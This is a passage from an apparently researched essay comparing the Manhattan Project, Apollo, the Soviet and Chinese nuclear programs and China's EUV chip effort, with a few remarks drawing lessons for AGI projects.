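The second method adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, the third adds 12.5 and a fourth would add about 6. In the 1950s economists at RAND, a research corporation that advised the US Air Force, likewise found that the benefit fell off quickly beyond three or four parallel trials.

Trying the three methods one after another would also give an 87.5 percent chance of success, but it could take three times as long. Richard Nelson, one of the RAND economists, argued in 1959 that parallel work suits cases where too little is known to choose confidently and there is too little time to try the options in turn. In his scheme, the sponsor pays for several cheap early studies and drops options as the estimates improve. Abernathy and Rosenbloom, in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, likewise describe carrying two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible.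 Groves went much further and carried three routes all the way to factories, at roughly $400 million to $500 million each.

The 87.5 percent figure assumes that the methods fail independently, but some problems would have defeated all of them. If the true amount of material needed had been at the top of the scientists' range, no plant could have made enough by 1945. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance of such an obstacle, and that each method otherwise has a two-in-three chance of working. Any one method still has a 50 percent chance overall (0.75 × 2/3), but the three together have only a 72 percent chance that at least one works (0.75 × (1 − 1/27)). More methods could never raise that above 75 percent, and if the methods always succeeded or failed together, extra ones would not help at all.

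The Manhattan methods were only partly independent. They used different physics, but they competed for the same engineers, materials and operators, and until 1944 the plans for both uranium and plutonium relied mainly on the same type of bomb. Merging competing AI laboratories would raise a similar problem. The merged project could still run several approaches, but the people choosing them would share one set of assumptions.

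### Running the plants in series

By the spring of 1944, none of the uranium methods was enriching well enough to supply a bomb, so each counted as a failure by the simple arithmetic above. But in June, Oppenheimer suggested from Los Alamos that one plant's output could be used as feed for another.

Philip Abelson had been working for the Navy on thermal diffusion. In this process, liquid uranium hexafluoride fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drift toward the hot side. The project's leaders had passed over the method earlier because it could not produce bomb-grade uranium in useful amounts. Oppenheimer proposed using it only as a first step, to enrich uranium slightly. Groves appointed a committee to study Abelson's work, then gave H. K. Ferguson 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant, to be supplied by the K-25 power station.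 The resulting plant, S-50, started producing in early 1945.

Slightly enriched feed helped because Y-12's machines could process only a limited number of atoms a day. If the uranium-235 in the feed rose from 0.72 percent to 0.9 percent, close to what S-50 achieved, the same machines would collect about a quarter more uranium-235. K-25 began feeding Y-12 in January 1945, and by April the operators had confirmed that the best sequence was S-50 to K-25 to Y-12.

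Lenfle thinks the economists missed this combination. They treated parallel development as a race in which the sponsor picks a winner, whereas Groves and Oppenheimer added a method partway through and joined it to two others. They could do this because all three plants produced uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, so one plant's output could serve as another's input without a redesign. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be joined in this way, so the project had to complete each separately.

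### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design, but it did not treat them equally. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another to form a critical mass, the amount that sustains a chain reaction. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of material from all sides until it becomes critical. Jones (1985) reports in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, that some senior staff strongly favored the gun because its mechanics were well established. The laboratory concentrated on a plutonium gun, the harder case, because any gun fast enough for plutonium would also work for uranium.

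Implosion began in April 1943 as a small project under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer, whose colleagues showed little enthusiasm for it. That changed later in the year, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and calculated that a faster implosion would need less material, and less pure material, than anyone had thought. Groves and Oppenheimer expanded the work that autumn but also kept the gun design.

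Scientists already knew that plutonium left in a reactor would pick up extra neutrons and form plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. They could not measure how much formed until reactor-made plutonium arrived from Oak Ridge in the spring of 1944. It fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Plutonium from Hanford would be worse, with several hundred times more stray neutrons than the gun design could tolerate. Those neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. A plant to remove the plutonium-240 would have taken many months to build.

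On 17 July 1944 Conant, Groves, Oppenheimer, Fermi and three others met in Chicago and stopped work on the plutonium gun. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves the next day that the measurements were new and might be wrong. He wanted to wind the work down so that the laboratory could return to it within a month and lose no more than a month's time. Within two weeks he had reorganized Los Alamos around implosion. He gave one new division the physics and another the explosives, and set up committees to coordinate them. The uranium gun, by then mostly an engineering job, continued with a smaller share of the staff.

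The project's speed had put it at serious risk, because Hanford was close to producing plutonium for which no one had a working weapon. Implosion required an almost perfectly symmetrical inward shock wave, which nobody had achieved. The first tests of explosive "lenses", charges shaped to focus the shock, went so badly that in December 1944 Groves and Conant ruled out using scarce uranium-235 in an implosion bomb and saved it for the gun-type bomb. Results improved early in 1945, and at the end of February the laboratory settled on an implosion design. Even then, Oppenheimer had a team at the California Institute of Technology build a second version with alternative features. The Military Policy Committee had also approved a 214-ton steel container to recover the plutonium if the first test fizzled, though the project never used it for that purpose.

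Groves predicted the timing of the engineering accurately but was too optimistic about implosion, which still needed research. In August 1944 he told General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, to expect five to eleven implosion bombs between March and June 1945. If implosion failed, he wrote, the first gun bomb would be ready around 1 August 1945. Los Alamos did not test an implosion bomb until 16 July 1945, after the period he had forecast. The gun forecast was almost exact, and American airmen dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

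The reorganization succeeded largely because of earlier decisions. A backup group had been studying implosion for more than a year, and the people who met in Chicago could cancel the main design in a day. Oppenheimer could also move staff between problems quickly because scientists across the laboratory followed one another's work through a weekly colloquium. The colloquium was an exception to the strict limits on information elsewhere in the project, and Groves tolerated it mostly for morale.

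### Method or a blank check?

In modern project management, the sponsor usually fixes the goal and design first, then funds each later phase only after a formal review. Groves wrote that he had decided almost from the start to abandon normal orderly procedures in building the plants. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch contrast the phased model with how the early landmark projects worked, and argue that the profession came to value control over flexibility and novelty. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a passage in which they describe experienced project managers reacting with distaste to the real story. A later chapter, *Has Megaproject management lost its way* (2017), credits Groves with seeing that large unforeseeable uncertainties called for different management skills.

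Lenfle argues that his conclusions hold even though the project had Roosevelt's full support, almost unlimited money and the urgency of war. A critic could say that with those advantages, perhaps any competent manager could have produced a bomb by 1945. Lenfle replies that abundant resources let Groves try a wide range of strategies, and that other projects face the same kind of uncertainty with less money. He does concede that with more time, the leaders would probably have done more basic research before building anything.

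The events of 1944 partly support him. By that spring the project had all the money it asked for and three routes under construction, but no route to a bomb was clearly going to work. It recovered by changing its plan, which cost little by its standards. S-50 took less than 1 percent of the total spending, and the reorganization of Los Alamos mainly moved people who were already there. Under the original plan, the same money would have produced a bomb later or not at all.

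Groves could combine partly working plants only because he had already paid for them. Y-12 alone accounted for a quarter of the project's spending through 1945, and the Army shut most of it down by the end of 1946, once K-25 could do the same job more cheaply. This spending meant that Groves did not have to guess in 1942 which method would work best. A sponsor with less money can still copy the cheaper parts of this approach, such as keeping a small team on the second-best design and giving someone the authority to switch. One successful project is not enough evidence to tell whether those measures would be enough without the duplicate factories.

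## Apollo: coordinating thousands of contractors

Apollo's parts had to work together on the day a crew depended on them, whereas Groves could rearrange half-working plants until they produced a bomb. NASA bought nearly all of those parts from companies. The historian Stephen Johnson repeats the usual figures of 20,000 contractors and 200 universities in *The Secret of Apollo*, but qualifies them with "purportedly". NASA dealt directly with only a few main contractors, which hired subcontractors, which hired others. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket. North American also built the command module, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, and Grumman built the lunar module, which landed there.

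In 1960 NASA's contractors had about three people working on its projects for each NASA employee, and by 1965 they had eleven, according to the working paper *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023).

### Methods from the missile programs

NASA took its management methods from the Air Force's long-range missile programs of the 1950s. General Bernard Schriever, who ran those programs, coined the term "concurrency" and relied on the practice, as Groves had. He found that missile test facilities needed 38 separate approvals. In 1955, with President Eisenhower's backing, he replaced most of this process with one committee and one yearly plan.

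The missile builders moved fast but did not keep track of design changes. Engineers from Ramo-Wooldridge, the Air Force's technical adviser, often agreed on changes with contractors in conversation, without written orders. When Air Force officials later negotiated the contracts, they found that their records did not match the contractors' designs and that costs had far exceeded the budget. Early Atlas missiles also failed often.

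The Air Force's remedy was configuration management. Officials kept an exact record of the approved design, called the configuration, and nobody could depart from it until a board had reviewed the effects on cost, schedule and other parts. This gave managers some control while design and production still overlapped.

NASA also had cost problems. The contract for its first crewed capsule, Mercury, rose from $19.5 million to $143.4 million, according to Edwards Air Force Base. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight in September 1963, asked the Air Force for General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the Minuteman missile. Eve Lichtgarn writes in a review of *The Secret of Apollo* that Mueller placed dozens of Air Force managers under Phillips. Phillips ran Apollo from Washington through program offices at the Houston, Huntsville and Florida space centers. Each office had the same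 five divisions as his own, so the head of testing in Houston had a direct counterpart in Washington.

### Choosing a route to the Moon

Systems engineering means defining, dividing, controlling and testing a complex product so that its parts work together. It starts with a requirement. For Apollo, President Kennedy set that requirement in 1961, which was to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the decade was out. Engineers had to turn this goal into a flight plan, then into a weight, thrust and power supply for each part.

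One plan was to fly a single large ship directly to the Moon's surface and back, which would have needed a rocket much bigger than the Saturn V. Another was to assemble the ship in Earth orbit from two Saturn V launches. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, came back up and docked with it. In 1961 he bypassed his superiors to press the idea.

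Its advantage follows from the rocket equation:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Descending from lunar orbit and returning to it takes a total change in speed of about 3.9 kilometers per second, and the lander's exhaust left at about 3.05. The ratio of starting mass to final mass is therefore about 3.6, so each ton that makes the round trip needs about 2.6 tons of propellant. The command module weighed nearly 6 tons, mostly because it had to survive the return through the atmosphere. Leaving it in orbit saved about 15 tons of propellant, roughly the weight of the fueled lunar module. The fuel for the trip home could also stay in orbit, which saved more propellant. With these savings, one Saturn V could carry everything.

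NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962, more than three years before any crew had brought two spacecraft together. If the spacecraft failed to dock in lunar orbit, two astronauts would die there with no possibility of rescue. Astronauts later practiced the maneuver in Earth orbit during Project Gemini, which cost $1.3 billion.

Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket center in Huntsville, gave up his preference for Earth-orbit rendezvous partly because lunar-orbit rendezvous was easier to manage. It let Grumman design a lander that flew only in a vacuum, while North American designed a capsule that never had to land on the Moon.

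### Interfaces

An interface is where two parts meet, through a bolt, a wire, a signal or a sequence of actions. Committees with members from each organization agreed on the details and recorded them in interface control documents, which bound both sides. George Low, who managed the spacecraft program in Houston from 1967, wanted as few connections as possible. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, he writes that only about 100 wires linked the Saturn V to the spacecraft, so one person could understand all of them. He guessed that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred or a thousand times as many people.

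Europe's rocket program shows what could go wrong at these boundaries. Britain, France and West Germany each built one stage of the Europa rocket, but ELDO, the joint organization in charge, could neither award contracts nor direct the engineering. According to Johnson, the connecting rings did not fit when German and Italian engineers first tried to join their sections. Every flight with more than one working stage failed, and all but one of those failures came from interface problems.

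### Controlling changes

NASA approved the design in steps. After each review, the approved version became the new baseline, and later changes had to go through the control boards.

| Review | What NASA checked |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | The general design, before detailed drawings |
| Critical design review | The detailed drawings, before manufacturing |
| First article configuration inspection | The first finished item, against its drawings |
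| Design certification review | The whole system's fitness to fly with a crew |
| Flight readiness review | The particular rocket, spacecraft and crew, before launch |

Phillips issued the rules in a 1964 manual that followed Air Force practice. *Moonport*, a history of the launch center in Florida, reports that staff there struggled to apply them to a program already under way. The center did not announce plans to adopt them until September 1965, and those plans allowed some flexibility.

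In Houston, panels handled small early changes, crew procedures and software. Larger changes, and every hardware change after delivery, went to the Configuration Control Board. Low chaired the board and made the final decisions, and its members included the center's technical directors and the contractors' program managers. Between June 1967 and July 1969 the board met 90 times, approved 1,341 changes and rejected 356. Low explained that staff had already screened out most changes not essential to safety.

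The board needed that range of members because a change in one place could cause trouble in another. After the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in January 1967, engineers gave the command module a new hatch. That and other safety changes made the module heavier, so the engineers had to enlarge the small parachutes that first slowed its descent.

A dispute about cable shows the chain of approval. *Race with the Decade* says that during the work to reduce fire risk, managers left the spacecraft's cable as it was, except for one bundle that workers would wrap. Aleck Bond, speaking for Houston's materials review board, asked Low to justify this. Low answered that the most senior Apollo managers at North American and NASA had made the decision, and that Bond's board could only recommend. But he required his own control board to assess every such deviation and forward it to Phillips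 in Washington for final review.

### All-up testing

Rocket engineers usually tested one stage at a time. The first four flights of the Saturn I, an earlier rocket, had a live first stage and dummy upper stages. In the fall of 1963 Mueller ordered "all-up" testing for the Saturn V. According to a NASA chronology (2023), the first flight would carry working versions of every stage and the spacecraft, as close as possible to the versions that would go to the Moon.

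This saved rockets and time. NASA spent $6.6 billion on the Saturn V and built fifteen, so each flight with dummy stages would have used up a very expensive rocket to test part of it. Apollo 11 flew on the sixth Saturn V. If NASA had followed the Saturn I pattern, the fourth would still have carried dummy stages.

Flying so many new parts together carried two risks: an early failure could destroy the upper stages before anyone learned how they worked, and engineers could struggle to trace a fault. The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4 in November 1967, went almost perfectly. The second, Apollo 6, suffered serious engine failures and damage to the structure that joined the rocket to the spacecraft. Apollo 4's success had been weak evidence of reliability, since a rocket that fails half the time has an even chance of a good first flight. NASA made repairs, tested them on the ground, and put a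 crew on the third Saturn V, which flew around the Moon in December 1968.

All-up testing depended on extensive tests before launch. Low reports that 5 percent of components otherwise ready to install failed vibration tests, and 10.3 percent failed temperature tests.

### Judging the contractors

The Air Force had hired Ramo-Wooldridge because it had too few engineers to direct missile makers itself. NASA considered a similar arrangement, and early in the program it asked General Electric to help integrate the whole vehicle. *Chariots for Apollo* and *Apollo Integration* describe how the space centers welcomed help with reliability and checkout but resisted giving another company authority over their work. The centers kept that authority, and General Electric became a consultant and data processor.

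The centers had engineers who could do some of the work themselves. Von Braun's staff built the first stages for the first two Saturn V flights before Boeing took over production, so they could tell when a contractor's explanation was poor.

Phillips used this knowledge against North American in late 1965. The command module and the Saturn V's second stage were both late and over budget, and he took a team to examine the company's management, engineering and workmanship. On 19 December he wrote to its president, Lee Atwood, that he was dissatisfied with both programs, and attached detailed criticisms. The company soon put a retired Air Force general in charge of the second stage. But NASA could not easily replace a contractor in the middle of the program, and the fire happened in a North American capsule thirteen months after the letter. Most members of Congress learned of the review only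 during the hearings that followed the fire.

NASA started with cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, like those of the Manhattan Project, but in 1966 it moved North American's spacecraft contract to an incentive fee, which shrinks when costs overrun. For example, a contract might have a target cost of $100 million and a target fee of $7 million, with the company bearing 20 percent of any overrun. If the company spends $110 million, its fee falls by $2 million, to $5 million. The incentive only works if the target cost stays meaningful, and each approved change could give the company grounds to ask for a higher target.

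### The Polaris objection

Phillips also brought in the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, as NASA (2013) notes in a review of Johnson's book. The Navy had developed it for Polaris, its submarine-launched missile. Planners draw every task as part of a network and give each one an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration. The expected time is:

(optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

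A task estimated to take 4 weeks at best, 6 most likely and 14 at worst has an expected duration of 7 weeks, because the most likely estimate counts four times in the average. The longest chain of dependent tasks sets the project's earliest finish date.

Polaris was ready ahead of its original schedule, and many people credited PERT. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky disagreed in *The Polaris System Development* (1972). He found that many engineers and contractors made little use of PERT, especially in the early years. Its charts and computers mainly persuaded Congress and Pentagon officials that the Navy had the project under control, so they left the project alone. He attributed the success to the project's high priority and to its leaders' skill in protecting their money and independence.

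Apollo's managers had the same reasons to impress outsiders. The Saturn V office had a Program Control Center, which a report for NASA credits with giving managers a clear view of the work. Both that report and Low's praise of his own board came from inside the program. But Sapolsky's criticism fits PERT better than it fits configuration management, because a schedule chart can be displayed without affecting anyone's work, while a contractor could not install a part that Low's board had rejected. In Europe, ELDO adopted some American procedures but lacked the authority to enforce them, which suggests that formal methods were not enough by themselves.

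### What Apollo cost

NASA's financial records were less orderly than its engineering records. At one undated meeting, NASA's cost estimators found discrepancies of 15 to 20 percent. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, divides his total of $25.8 billion into $20.6 billion in direct costs and $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. This split explains why some sources put Apollo's cost at about $20 billion and others at $25 billion. His total is within 1.6 percent of the figure NASA gave Congress in 1973.

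The Planetary Society estimates that NASA spent $9.4 billion on rockets and $8.1 billion on spacecraft for Apollo. The Saturn V alone cost more than the command, service and lunar modules combined.

NASA's total budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4 percent of federal spending. It then fell, to 1.9 percent of federal spending by 1970. The peak came three years before the landing because most of the money paid for design, factories and test equipment. The Planetary Society argues that this early funding helped Apollo meet its deadline, and that most later NASA programs lacked such funding and missed their deadlines.

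### What the economy gained

Politicians often cite Apollo as proof that large research programs make the whole economy more productive. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this using manufacturing data for large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA chose firms that were already strong, so they could not just compare places that won contracts with places that did not. Instead, they identified which industries in which counties had the right skills before NASA existed. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space program needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. They then compared the growth of these industries with that of other local industries, before and after the space race began.

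In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that output, employment and capital in the favored industries grew by about 35 to 50 percent more than elsewhere. The gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. Firms became larger but not much more productive, and the effects were no bigger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Kantor thinks this is because Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development.

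*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) puts Apollo's fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar spent, at about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for typical government spending. The 2023 working paper gave a multiplier of 1.6, about the same as other spending, and described the effects as "meaningful", while the published version calls them "only modest". The estimate evidently depends heavily on method, though neither version found that Apollo did better than ordinary spending.

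The study leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and industries other than manufacturing, so it may miss some benefits. Like Gross and Sampat's study of wartime research, it compares places with one another, so it would also miss the benefits of ideas that spread evenly across the country. *Space exploration and economic growth* uses a model of the whole economy in which space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised GDP by an average of 2.2 percent after twenty years. A national model can count benefits that reached everyone, but it makes it harder to separate the effects of space spending from those of other changes at the time, such as the spread of computers. Whalley recommends judging a project like Apollo by how much the country values completing the mission.

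## Catching up with a rival: the Soviet and Chinese weapons programs

Soviet and Chinese weapons builders knew from a rival's success that no hidden obstacle would defeat every method. In the earlier example of parallel development, a pioneer facing a 25 percent risk of such an obstacle had a 50 percent chance of success using one method and 72 percent using three. Without that risk, a follower's chances are 67 percent with one method and 96 percent with three. A follower using one method is therefore almost as likely to succeed as a pioneer using three.

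### What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

Soviet physicists knew before Hiroshima that a bomb was plausible. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated that about ten kilograms of material could sustain an explosive chain reaction. That October a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists had concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did not act on the report. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

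Stalin approved a small atomic research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway estimates that the project had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more. Soviet leaders had had good evidence about the bomb for years, but they made it their first priority only after an American bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

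On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's war cabinet, the State Defense Committee, created a Special Committee to run everything from uranium mining to building the bomb (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). Beria chaired the Special Committee, whose nine members included the head of the state planning agency and two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Under it, a First Chief Directorate managed the laboratories and plants. Boris Vannikov, until then the munitions minister, headed the directorate. Stalin gave the committee its own budget line and barred other organizations from asking what the directorate was doing. He also put Beria in charge of all Soviet spying abroad on atomic work.

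Groves had to threaten the War Production Board to get the highest priority rating, while Beria had the Soviet Union's chief planner on his committee. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study in the US Defense Department's collection, credits the centrally planned economy with letting Soviet leaders concentrate people, materials and money on the project. Central planning helped, but the United States concentrated its resources faster by using wartime controls over private firms.

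Kurchatov advised on every part of the work, a broader role than any Manhattan Project scientist had. Khariton ran the weapons laboratory, which opened in 1946 at Sarov, east of Moscow. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* dates Stalin's meeting with Kurchatov to 25 January 1946. Stalin told him to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

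According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet program in 1951. They included about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, over 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. These figures date from two years after the first Soviet test, so they don't measure the workforce needed to build the first bomb.

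### What the spies supplied

In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service released documents on its wartime atomic spying. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) calls their level of detail extraordinary. The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos. He gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and reported that reactor-made plutonium fissions spontaneously, which was new to Soviet scientists because they had no plutonium to measure. The same discovery had forced Oppenheimer to abandon the plutonium gun in 1944, so Kurchatov could avoid pursuing that design.

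The US government also gave some information away when it published the Smyth Report within days of Hiroshima. This official account of the project named the main routes to bomb material but left out implosion.

Khariton and Kurchatov chose to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. But most of the Manhattan Project's money had gone into producing enriched uranium and plutonium, and the Soviet Union still had to produce its own. Spies sent information about reactors and separation plants, but Soviet industry had to build them. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. Most of it eventually came from Eastern Europe, after prospectors found large deposits in the Ore Mountains of the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946.

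The plants caused long delays. Engineers had to shut the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had promised to deliver a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. Kurchatov's team tested the copied bomb on 29 August 1949. The test still surprised American intelligence, which had given mid-1953 as the most probable date.

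### How much time spying saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet program are rough. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from it. In his 2018 interview, he said only that Soviet physicists could have proceeded without the intelligence, but more slowly. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let him bypass many labor-intensive phases. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* credits unnamed historians with an estimate of one to two years. MiGFlug is a commercial site, so the figure carries little weight by itself.

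The dates of the two programs support that range, however. Without Fuchs, Kurchatov's team would probably have discovered the spontaneous fission problem only when its reactor produced plutonium, in 1948 or 1949. Los Alamos, which already had a backup group studying implosion, needed a year to get from that discovery to a test. The alternative was a gun-type uranium bomb, but the Soviets did not have the enriched uranium for one until 1951. By either route, the first test would have come around 1950 or 1951, or somewhat later if the work had gone badly.

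Espionage saved the Soviets less time than it could have, partly because Beria distrusted the intelligence and Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where it came from. They credited him with remarkable intuition and redid much of the work themselves. A shortage of uranium also limited the time saved. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov believed it saved a year on the first experimental reactor, so the find may have been worth nearly as much to the program as the intelligence from Fuchs.

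Theft would matter more to an AGI project than it did to these weapons programs. A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called model weights. A thief who copied them would need computers to run the model but would not have to repeat the training.

Copying also passes on the rival's mistakes. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow the ideas for a hydrogen bomb that Edward Teller's group had discussed at Los Alamos in 1946. Soviet leaders set up two teams. Zeldovich's team received the intelligence and worked on a design that both countries later abandoned as unworkable. Igor Tamm's team did not see the intelligence. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's team, proposed a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested this design in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons.

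### What coercion added and cost

Prisoners from the labor camps did much of the construction. Avraami Zavenyagin, the directorate's first deputy head, had run the Norilsk nickel works in the Arctic, which prisoners had built. The state could send prisoners anywhere and they could not leave, so forced labor avoided the heavy turnover the Americans had at Hanford.

Scientists and engineers lived in closed cities, fenced towns that were left off public maps and closed to outsiders without a permit. Sarov was renamed Arzamas-16, and the plutonium center in the Urals was called Chelyabinsk-40. Residents had better food and housing than most Soviet citizens, but in the early years they could seldom leave. The secret police also ran sharashkas, prison design bureaus where arrested specialists worked under guard. Before and during the war, these mostly designed aircraft and other weapons. The atomic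 project had a similar institution at Sungul in the Urals, where prisoners studied the effects of radiation alongside captured German scientists.

The leading physicists were free men, and some could refuse to take part. Sakharov turned down the atomic bomb project more than once before he joined the hydrogen bomb work. Those who joined knew they might be punished if they failed. In one story, Beria prepared a list of punishments in case the first test failed, then used it to hand out medals instead. Holloway thinks the story is untrue but captures how the scientists saw their position.

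Beria's distrust did not help the physics. When Kurchatov started the experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. Kapitsa left the committee after writing to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. Fear also encouraged copying the American design, because a design that had already worked was the safest choice for people who would be held responsible for a failure. In 1951 the laboratory tested its own design, which was lighter and had nearly twice the yield of the copy.

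Beria protected scientists he needed. When Party officials came to Sarov to investigate the physicist Lev Altshuler, who had defended genetics against the official doctrine, Khariton told Beria that he needed him, and Altshuler kept his job. The review of Holloway's book quotes his conclusion that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". The physicists probably did good work because of this protection and in spite of the threats. In their haste, the managers of Chelyabinsk-40 exposed workers to heavy doses of radiation and dumped waste in a nearby river. In 1957 a waste tank at the site exploded in what became known as the Kyshtym accident.

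### China: help, then none

In 1999 the Chinese government coined the label "Two Bombs, One Satellite" for its early work on nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites. When China began, a rival had already shown that an atomic bomb was possible, and China had help from an ally, the Soviet Union. The two countries signed a nuclear agreement in 1955, and in 1957 the Soviets promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb.

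According to Shen and Xia's *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China with nuclear energy because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a struggle at home. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 alarmed Moscow, and in June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew the promise of a model bomb. By August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists. Shen and Xia still conclude that the aid laid the foundation for China's program.

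*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects the Soviet claim that Soviet aid saved China at least 15 years, and treats the aid as a hindrance in the longer term. There is some truth to this. Chinese physicists spent months repeating a calculation by hand because their answer disagreed with a Soviet adviser's figure, which turned out to be wrong. But the Lanzhou plant that enriched the uranium for China's first bomb relied on Soviet equipment. The aid helped most with production, which was the harder part of the program, as it had been for the Soviets.

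Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed military research, argued for continuing alone. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and some leaders wanted to suspend work on strategic weapons. Nie and his allies prevailed with Mao's support. Nie asked army commands to send meat, fish and soybeans to the research institutes, and this food kept the scientists working while people starved in the provinces where the plants were located.

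In November 1962 the Party created a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, with seven vice premiers and seven ministers. Much like Beria's committee, it had to make every ministry deliver parts and materials on time, but it was led by the head of government instead of the chief of secret police. China tested a 22-kiloton uranium bomb on 16 October 1964 and a 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. Its physicists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb in 1961, well before the uranium test.

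By 1967 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and the educated classes, had reached the institutes. Zhou put the institutes under military control and drew up a list of scientists to protect. These measures kept the work going but did not protect everyone. A mob beat the missile materials expert Yao Tongbin to death in June 1968. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had persuaded the government to revive its satellite plans, killed himself that October, eighteen months before China launched its first satellite in April 1970. The government honored both men in 1999.

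### From decision to test

A program's start date can mean when a government first approved serious work or when it fully committed itself. The table gives both dates and includes Britain as a third follower.

| Country | First approval | Full commitment | First test | Years from first approval | Years from full commitment | Years from first test to two-stage hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
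| United States | October 1941 | June 1942 | July 1945 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| USSR | September 1942 | August 1945 | August 1949 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Britain | Late summer 1941 | January 1947 | October 1952 | About 11 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| China | January 1955 | May 1958 | October 1964 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

The Chinese dates are the least certain. Historians often date China's decision to build nuclear weapons to a meeting Mao held in January 1955, but the Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012) dates it to May 1958.

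On either count, the United States was the fastest to a first bomb. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still took longer than the Soviet Union. The three followers knew that a bomb would work, which reduced their risk of choosing badly, but they lacked America's industry and had less money and fewer engineers to spare. The order reverses for the hydrogen bomb. By then each country had its plants and trained staff, and the later ones knew from the start that a much larger weapon was possible.

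### China's effort to make its own chips

Chinese leaders now call for a "new whole-nation system" for critical technologies. The Party sets the goal and the state supplies money, as in the 1960s, but companies do much of the work and are supposed to sell the results. Advanced chips, including those for AI, are a main target. The hardest tools to replace are the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China.

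Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and had produced EUV light since early 2025, but it had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

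The evidence varies by claim. Two unnamed people described the prototype and its targets. Four described the electronics company Huawei's role, and only one described the optics breakthrough. Public records support parts of the background, such as recruitment bonuses, patents by a former ASML manager and auctions of old ASML equipment. ASML confirmed that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Chinese officials and Huawei did not respond. Coverage such as Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) repeated the Reuters findings without independently confirming them.

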